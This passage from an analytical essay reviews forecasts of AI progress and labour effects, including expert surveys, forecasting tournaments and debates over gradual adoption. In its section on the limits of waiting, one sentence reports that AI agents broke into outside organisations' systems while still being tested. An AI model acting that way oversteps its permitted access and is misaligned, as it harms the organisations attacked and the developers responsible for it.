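The two lists agree about telemarketers and surgeons but nearly reverse the order of roofers and writers. Frey and Osborne had assumed that the obstacles to automation would be creativity, social skill and handling objects in untidy surroundings. Language models overcame much of the creative obstacle before robots overcame the physical one. Lack of data, which OpenAI blamed for its trouble with robots, was much less of a problem for text. Roofing may still prove easy to automate by 2033, but a teenager who used the 2013 list to choose between roofing and writing would have been wrong about which job AI would affect first.

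Part of the uncertainty came from how researchers estimated the risk, not from the technology. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, looked at the tasks individual workers did instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike, and estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk.

The employment figures are also in dispute. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. In the August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement...*, employment in this group was 19% below that of their peers. The original study compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year for a whole firm can't easily explain the gap. A hiring freeze might explain it, since it affects first-time job seekers more than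 people who already have jobs.

Other researchers found little or no effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant change in earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT came out.

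These results can all be true. If young workers in the most exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, a 19% fall in their number would reduce total employment by only about 0.4%, which could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. The distinction matters to governments because helping graduates look for a first job takes a much smaller programme than helping a fifth of the workforce.

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) look at the profession where AI is furthest along. They describe much office work as a sandwich of deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that better capabilities alone won't automate the other two. They conclude that the evidence is already strong enough to reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI passes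 some threshold of capability. Willison (2026), a software developer who endorsed the essay in a post of the same name, notes that New York added a question about AI to its official layoff notices in March 2025. Employers may have reasons not to answer it frankly, and a firm that only stops hiring juniors files no notice.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). This pattern fits the sandwich.

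### The case for gradual consequences

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the general argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They claim that AI will transform the economy over decades, and that existing kinds of institution can deal with the effects as they appear.

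"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that methods are becoming more general, and describes progress as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. But a better method has to be turned into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to change around it, and each of these steps can only happen so fast. Social media companies, for instance, use increasingly general learning methods to choose what to show people, yet the complete systems can still need around a million lines of custom code.

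The harm that errors can do is a large part of why new AI methods are slow to come into use. AlphaZero could learn chess in hours because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers can't let a car learn by crashing. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, in areas such as insurance and criminal justice, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

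Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came when owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. A forecaster in the 1880s who understood electric motors perfectly would still have predicted these gains a generation too early.

One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used it.

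If effects arrive this slowly, governments can respond to evidence instead of forecasts. After automated trading apparently contributed to a stock-market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. Cruise, a self-driving car company with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Premise 3 could then be true without causing much trouble, because people would have time to observe the consequences and would not need to foresee them.

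### Adoption in 2026 and the limits of waiting

Recent adoption figures mostly fit this view. On the same Census Bureau question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use it in just under five years and 80% in just under ten. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found faster growth among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of which were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

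Gradual change so far doesn't guarantee gradual change later. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that impacts may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Clark, in an essay on his website, argues that if AI advances as much as he expects, people cannot treat it as a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, because their speed limits apply to organisations and would remain even if AI methods improved much faster. The remaining disagreement, which adoption figures from 2026 can't settle, is about whether very capable AI could remove those limits itself, for example by redesigning a company's work without years of trial and error.

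Slow arrival also doesn't ensure a timely response. Collingridge argued that people come to depend on a technology during the same years in which they learn about it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that social media followed a different course from cars and aviation. Billions of people adopted social media over more than a decade, while legislators could see it happening, and Clark's example of videos made to hold small children's attention comes from that period.

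The larger difficulty is that some consequences do not depend on widespread adoption. AI can't affect employment or productivity faster than thousands of firms change, but one criminal with a capable model can cause harm on the first day of using it. *AI as Normal Technology*, which does not cover military AI, places the risks of AI mainly in its deployment rather than its development. Yet in 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations while OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing the agents.

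Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this calls for ordinary computer security, and their essay does recommend giving AI systems access only to what they need for a task. That may well be the right remedy, but developers would have to apply it before they test a model, when the model has no customers and doesn't yet appear in adoption figures.

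## Which capabilities experts expected next, and what arrived

When Wiblin asked in 2019 what AI would be able to do in five, 10, 15 and 20 years, none of his guests gave a date for any specific capability.

Brundage said he liked this sort of question but found it very difficult. In 2018 he and Clark had helped write a report on malicious uses of AI, with scenarios the group thought plausible within five to ten years. Some involved machine-written text, but the group hadn't known how fast the technology would improve, or that language would make such a big jump compared with images. Clark, who doubted that anyone could see much beyond three years, said people are very bad at imagining steep growth. Askell added that technical obstacles are also hard to foresee.

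Clark also says in the 80,000 Hours transcript that he briefed officials on where the technology might go over the next four to five years. He says they planned that far ahead but rarely heard a coherent technical account. His job therefore required him to forecast slightly further ahead than he trusted his forecasts.

Clark was more specific when Wiblin asked about malicious uses in the next couple of years. He expected drones that steer themselves with pre-trained models to become a huge policy concern. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have since used drones that can keep following a target after the pilot loses the radio link. Clark also expected people to flood public discussion with incoherent machine-made text, though such text is now fluent. He expected governments to start distinguishing human speech from AI speech, and China has required labels on AI-generated content since September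 2025.

Clark also advised anyone with firm views on AI timelines to spend time working with real robots, which he had found humbling, and that advice has held up well. Nobody in the passage on future capabilities mentioned programming, where AI has since advanced furthest.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year date has passed, but it is hard to tell whether the forecast was right, because respondents were judging what would be feasible and nobody keeps a count of feasible tasks.

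### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers four times when they expect AI to reach particular capabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey. In 2016 the team invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so that people with strong views about it would be no more likely to take part.

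The main question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. To get one date from hundreds of answers, the researchers follow three steps:

1. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.
2. Software fits a smooth curve through the three points.
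3. The researchers average everyone's curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that fitting and averaging the curves both require judgement. This procedure gave 2061 for the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues gave 2057 when they compared their respondents with those of another survey, apparently because they used the median of the individual answers.

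AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the survey at the same two conferences, with almost identical questions. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded the survey to six publication venues. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 responses. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake.

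| Survey | Responses analysed | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The last column comes from a differently worded question. AI Impacts asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest survey, this date was 56 years later than the HLMI date, although it should be no later, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation.

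The forecast is 2042 or 2098 depending on wording that should have made little difference, and AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests and puzzles, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and plumbers.

Forecasts even depend on whether the question fixes the probability or the number of years. AI Impacts asks some people in which year the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will reach 50%, and others what the chance will be in a given number of years. In a 2017 summary of the first survey, Grace reported that the median answer to the first version was 40 years, but when she asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. She and her colleagues had no evidence about which version produces better forecasts, so they averaged the two.

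Answers also varied by where researchers had studied as undergraduates. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference.

A low response rate is a problem if the people who answer differ from those who don't. In 2016 Grace and colleagues found only small differences between the two groups in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin, but this couldn't rule out a difference in their opinions about AI. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued that researchers who worry less about AI may not have opened the 2023 survey.

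The forecast dates could be biased too early or too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But according to Portfolio, the latest survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues.

### How the HLMI date moved

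The HLMI date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by 12 years in about 14 months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and by another five over the next 14 months. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the 12-year change as 13 years, which implies a date of 2060 instead of 2059 in the 2022 survey.

All three revisions were in the same direction. People who use evidence well should sometimes be surprised by slow progress and sometimes by fast, so nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise next. The revisions are consistent with researchers reacting too slowly, but three are too few to show it, especially since the sample changed in 2023.

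*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a separate survey, conducted in 2019, between the first two. Its 296 researchers expected many milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016. The survey team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so the dates are hard to compare with those from AI Impacts.

### The tasks named in 2016

In the first survey, Grace and colleagues also asked about particular tasks and jobs. The median predicted dates were 2024 for translation, 2026 for high-school essays, 2027 for truck driving, 2031 for retail work, 2049 for a bestselling book and 2053 for surgery. Respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 listed milestones within ten years. Some of these dates came from as few as 24 people, because each respondent saw only part of the list.

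Machine translation (MT) between widely spoken languages arrived roughly when experts expected, though the 2024 findings of the main annual MT contest were subtitled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". AI could write school essays earlier than experts expected. In 2023, Herbold and colleagues reported that teachers had rated ChatGPT's argumentative essays above those of secondary-school students.

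Experts did not expect AI to drive trucks until 2027. The company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. In surgery, a robot from Johns Hopkins University performed one phase of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs in 2025 without a person controlling it. The organs had been removed from the pigs, so the robot is still a long way from working as a surgeon.

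Two other milestones on the list have had opposite outcomes. Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker in about six years, by 2022. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, in about 34 years, by 2050.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding laundry in October 2024, two years after the expected date, and the milestone also required folding as fast as a shop worker. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition, where the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model may have had some unfair help. Even so, few respondents in 2016 are likely to have expected AI to reach this level in mathematics before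 it met the laundry milestone.

Researchers can also misjudge what AI can already do. In the 2022 survey, they expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs by about 2027. A year later they moved the date up to 2025, although models available at the time could probably already do it.

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching several milestones by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further for a particular use. AI has since made good progress on fine-tuning. RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems, includes a task to fine-tune GPT-2. By the end of 2025, the best AI score on RE-Bench was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts.

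### Forecasts of mathematics and exams

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI systems' scores on several benchmarks. These included MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics.

The best system at the time scored about 7% on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but Google's Minerva scored 50.3%. They had not expected scores to pass 50% until 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. But progress was slower than they expected on an image recognition benchmark in which someone deliberately alters the pictures to fool the system.

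In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, ran a larger exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were specialists and superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. Among other things, they predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The specialists' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035.

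In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported systems that had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. One unlikely event is not enough to discredit a forecaster, but the Institute found that both groups had also underestimated AI on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Superforecasters were further off than specialists there too, so their general forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about AI.

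### Forecasts for 2025

Later forecasts of benchmarks were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the predictions of 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most had worked in AI for five years or less, if at all, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were not typical experts.

The experts' median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They underestimated progress on using ordinary computer programs, where they predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%, and on cybersecurity contests, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%.

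On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, forecasters predicted a top score of 88%, but the best was 80.9%. The shortfall puzzled Epoch AI, which estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests had rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would have scored about 84%. Some correct solutions may pass, so the real ceiling was probably higher, but flaws in the benchmark still caused part of the forecasters' error.

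The same people were less accurate about events outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

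People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 were about as accurate on one-year benchmark forecasts as those who expected it later. So a good record on those forecasts is weak evidence about whose HLMI date to believe.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

Since 2025 the Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. Many of its questions concern 2030 or later, so there is little to score yet. The Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The median expert still expected more than the public did. For example, Portfolio reports that the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the public.

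One of the panel's best-known results is disputed. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and writes prize-worthy novels, and a 28% chance of slow progress. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid progress. The answers are therefore forecasts of a future vote, and may differ a lot from the chance experts give each scenario.

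### Capabilities that experts expected too early

In April 2019, a month after the podcast came out, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began its first robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Its rival Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026, Waymo said it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, with a fleet of a few thousand cars.

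People in several cities use self-driving cars every day, but the forecasts were wrong about how long it would take to handle rare situations safely and to expand from one city to the next.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, a period that ends in November 2026. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that vacancy rates for radiology jobs were also at a record high.

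Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. That narrower claim was closer to the truth. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%. But Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over 44% of that work for every kind of scan, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's time, which hospitals could easily fill by ordering more scans.

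Askell's hopes in the 2019 interview included systems that give accurate diagnoses from medical images. She gave no date and did not say they would replace anyone, so her expectation has held up better than Hinton's.

Household robots are further behind. Robot vacuum cleaners are common, but general housework requires handling soft, fragile and unfamiliar objects in a different room each time. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, with deliveries planned for 2026. The company said an employee could remotely guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do by itself. That employee would be able to see inside the buyer's home.

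### The record

| Forecast | Date made | Date expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2016 | 2024 | Roughly on time for widely spoken languages |
| High-school essays | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Folding laundry like a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | First convincing demonstrations in 2024 |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | About 2050 | Reported in 2025, on published problems |
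| Truck driving | 2016 | 2027 | Not due; limited service from 2025 |
| Retail work, a bestselling book, surgery | 2016 | 2031, 2049, 2053 | Not due |
| AI better than radiologists (Hinton) | 2016 | 2021 to 2026 | Useful for some images; more radiologists in training |
| A million Tesla robotaxis (Musk) | 2019 | 2020 | First service in 2025 |
| 12.7% on MATH | 2021 | June 2022 | 50.3% |
| 57.1% on MMLU | 2021 | June 2022 | 67.5% |
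| Over 50% on MATH | 2021 | 2025 | June 2022 |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2022 | 2030 (specialists), 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 |
| 40% on FrontierMath | About January 2025 | End of 2025 | 40.7% |
| 88% on SWE-bench Verified | About January 2025 | End of 2025 | 80.9% |
| 62% on Cybench (cybersecurity) | About January 2025 | End of 2025 | 82% |
| $16 billion in revenue for three AI companies | About January 2025 | End of 2025 | $30.4 billion |

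### Do the errors follow a pattern?

The clearest pattern is that AI reached goals in mathematics and writing earlier than forecast, while driving, housework and replacing a whole profession have taken longer. This resembles the reversal of roofers and writers in Frey and Osborne's list of jobs.

Part of the pattern may come from who made the forecasts. Musk was selling cars and Hinton was promoting a method he had helped invent, whereas most of the forecasts that proved too cautious came from surveys and tournaments. But salesmanship cannot explain why, in the 2016 survey, the same population of researchers was too optimistic about laundry and far too pessimistic about the Putnam.

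The effect of looking further ahead is less clear. MATH scores passed 50% in less than a quarter of the time forecasters expected. AI reached olympiad gold in about three years, while specialists had expected eight and superforecasters 13. It matched the best Putnam entrants in about nine years instead of the expected 34. In these cases progress took between about a fifth and two fifths of the expected time, so the error in years was largest for the longest forecasts. But these are some of the biggest surprises on record, and a fair sample would include more cases like translation.

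One-year forecasts were also unreliable. The 2021 forecast for MATH was off by a factor of four after less than a year, while the 2025 forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact. By 2025, forecasters had seen several years of fast progress and had more trend data. The AI Digest's respondents also expected faster progress than most people do, which helped because progress was fast that year.

Tasks that are easy to check are overrepresented in the forecasting record, because nobody can score a forecast without a clear result. AI also tends to improve fastest on tasks that software can check, so the record overstates how often AI capabilities arrive earlier than forecast.

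Suppose people care about 100 capabilities. Thirty are easy to check, and 80% of those arrive earlier than experts forecast. The other 70 are hard to check, and 20% of those arrive early. In total, 38 of the 100 arrive early. But if the published record covers 25 of the easily checked capabilities and only five of the others, about 21 of its 30 forecasts will be for capabilities that arrived early. Someone reading the record would conclude that experts are too cautious 70% of the time, when the true figure is 38%.

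Revenue is a partial answer to this objection. Customers judge for themselves whether a product is worth paying for, and forecasters still underestimated revenue. But customers may be paying mainly for help with programming, where results are also relatively easy to check.

### Current forecasts

In 2026 forecasters still disagree by decades about when AI will match people at most work. Their definitions differ too.

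Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two questions on general AI. The easier one, on "weakly general AI", requires one system to pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and to do well on a language puzzle, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The harder one requires a system to pass a longer Turing test, answer exam and programming questions, and use robotics to assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks about AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

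Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that models how fast AI might develop, had a median forecast of around 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Epoch AI. Definitions of AGI vary, but it usually means AI that can do roughly everything people can do. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, defines it as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

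| Source | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Lifland | AGI | About 2031 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The harder tests, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
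| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | All occupations can be automated | 2098 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* come from a survey in April and May 2026. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. Their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%, and the date with a 50% chance would be later.

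Different definitions explain only some of the disagreement. HLMI should take longer to reach because it includes physical work, which the Institute's standard does not, yet the AI Impacts date is earlier. The two groups must also disagree about the pace of progress or about how to answer such questions.

Forecasters disagree partly because they differ on how much benchmarks reveal about useful work. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores next year and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart, if one of them thinks the scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do a job.

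Another reason is that AI may speed up AI research, so that each system helps the next arrive sooner. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the doubling time of METR's task horizon at 4 to 4.5 months, and its models allow for this feedback. Astral Codex Ten calls the size of the feedback one of the biggest gaps in its own forecast, because nobody knows how much progress a huge number of AI researchers could make with limited computing power. The same post says AGI might come later because AI may need a better way to learn on the job, compute may run short around 2028, and training data may be scarce for work at the top of the human range.

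The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) forecasts that AI will improve in many specialised fields by 2028 to 2030. It notes that if trends continue, AI would reach the level of researchers in some sciences within a few years. But it reports that experts disagree about how large these advances will be and when they will come.

The latest AI Impacts survey was also almost two years old by October 2026. The median HLMI date moved about four years earlier between 2023 and 2024. If it had kept moving at that rate, it would now be around 2034. That would remove most of the gap with Metaculus, but there is no evidence yet that researchers have kept revising their dates that quickly.

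None of the dates in the table is a forecast of when AI will do most of the work. Astral Codex Ten gives a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in less than ten years. Ten years after 2034 is 2044, and a government planning for unemployment would need the later date more.

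## The case for forecasting five to twenty years ahead

When Wiblin asked about planning horizons in a 2019 interview for 80,000 Hours, Clark said OpenAI designed its policy work to hold up over the long term and hoped it would also help in the short term. His example was getting government agencies, academics and other outsiders to measure AI progress, which he said would improve debates straight away and would be necessary for sensible policy on much more powerful systems. None of the guests said how they divided their attention between the next couple of years and the next couple of decades.

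Brundage was less sure how far work on present problems would carry over to later ones. He thought nobody had to solve everything within a year or two, but he wanted to stop people from settling into the wrong institutions and norms, such as treating AI as an arms race.

Askell thought most good measures would work over either period, except when a group would act differently if it expected a difficult result in three months instead of a year. She suggested doing some work on the assumption that time is short, because people who have already spent a year thinking about a possible surprise can respond quickly if it happens.

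All three were looking for actions that make sense whatever the date, which takes much less foresight than premise 5 requires. Even Askell's example compared three months with a year, not two years with twenty. Their answers establish a need for forecasts five to twenty years ahead only if policies take years to build, early choices are hard to reverse, forecasts at this range contain usable information, and work on present problems does not automatically prepare for later ones.

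### How long policies take

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and rich countries had stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996, 22 years after the warning.

A flood in 1953 killed 307 people in England. Parliament authorised a barrier across the Thames in 1972, and it came into operation in 1982. Its designers had to estimate how high the water might rise by 2030. They allowed for a faster rise than has happened so far, but this error did no harm, and the authorities now plan to rely on the barrier until about 2070.

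The third example is a new technology, in vitro fertilisation. The first baby conceived this way was born in Britain in 1978. The government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, Parliament passed a law in 1990, and a new regulator opened in 1991, 13 years after the birth. The computer scientist Nick Jennings recommended this process as a good model at a hearing on robotics and AI, transcribed in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016).

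Governments can also act much faster in an emergency, so perhaps they should wait for one. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, and regulators approved the first vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

Covid-19 vaccines were developed quickly partly because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and the method used to make the vaccines. Emergency powers let a government close schools overnight, but they do not produce trained inspectors, technical standards or a treaty. The EU's rules for high-risk AI, for example, will take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

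A better objection is that a lack of foresight does not explain every delay. The Thames Barrier began operating 29 years after the flood, but building it took only about eight of those years. Much of the rest was spent arguing about where to put it and how to let ships through, even though everyone already knew that London could flood. A faster decision would have helped more than a better forecast, and the same may be true of some AI policies. Premise 4 therefore holds best for measures that need construction, international agreement or new expertise, because a government cannot remove those delays just by deciding faster.

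### Early choices that last

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave evidence at the same hearing on 24 May 2016. When the committee's chair asked what legislators should be thinking about immediately, Cotton-Barratt replied that it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and that legislators should not try to write them. But he said that when they made rules for the technology of the next few years, they should try to keep those rules robust to "quite radical improvements in capabilities", because early arrangements tend to last.

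Suppose a law requires a bank to have an employee check every loan decision that software makes. This works when the software makes 100 decisions a day. If it makes a million, the bank must either stop using it or have employees approve decisions they haven't read. Cotton-Barratt suggested that software could make small decisions alone, but that a person should have a meaningful part in any sufficiently important one. This principle might last longer because it depends on what is at stake rather than on how good or fast the software is.

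In 1984 Warnock's committee proposed a rule of this kind, that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament put the limit into the 1990 law, when scientists could not yet keep an embryo alive that long. In May 2016, the month of Cotton-Barratt's evidence, two teams reported growing embryos for 12 to 13 days and said they had stopped because of the limit, which had by then been in place for 26 years.

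Stickiness can also be a reason to wait, because mistaken rules last too. In 1865 Parliament, with steam-powered road engines in mind, required someone carrying a red flag to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. It relaxed the rule in 1878 but did not exempt light motor cars until 1896. A law written for an imagined technology may not fit the technology that actually arrives.

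But waiting does not avoid the problem, because companies and their customers also build habits around the absence of a rule, as Collingridge argued. A legislature can reduce both dangers by writing a review date into the law.

Cotton-Barratt's advice also requires less forecasting than it seems to. A legislator doesn't need to know when software will become a thousand times faster to ask whether a rule would still work if it did. The 14-day limit was based on a view about embryos, not on a prediction that scientists would grow them to day 13 in 2016. The difficulty of changing early choices is therefore a good reason to think about what may become possible, but a weaker reason to try to predict when.

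### The record of long-range forecasts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question was whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. The forecasters assigned a probability to each outcome, for countries inside and outside their field.

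Tetlock scored forecasters on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures how closely their stated probabilities matched how often events happened, and discrimination measures how well they separated events that happened from those that did not. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, compared the scores for short-term forecasts (one or two years ahead) with those for long-term forecasts (mostly three to five years ahead). The table converts these scores using Tetlock's own guide to interpreting them.

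| Forecasts | Average gap between probability and frequency | Share of the variation predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 percentage points | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 16 percentage points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 15 percentage points | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 14 percentage points | 13% |

Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of expert predictions in this study "declined toward chance five years out". The decline in the table is small, but the experts' accuracy was low to begin with. Even over one or two years, they predicted only about a sixth of the variation, and people from other fields did almost as well.

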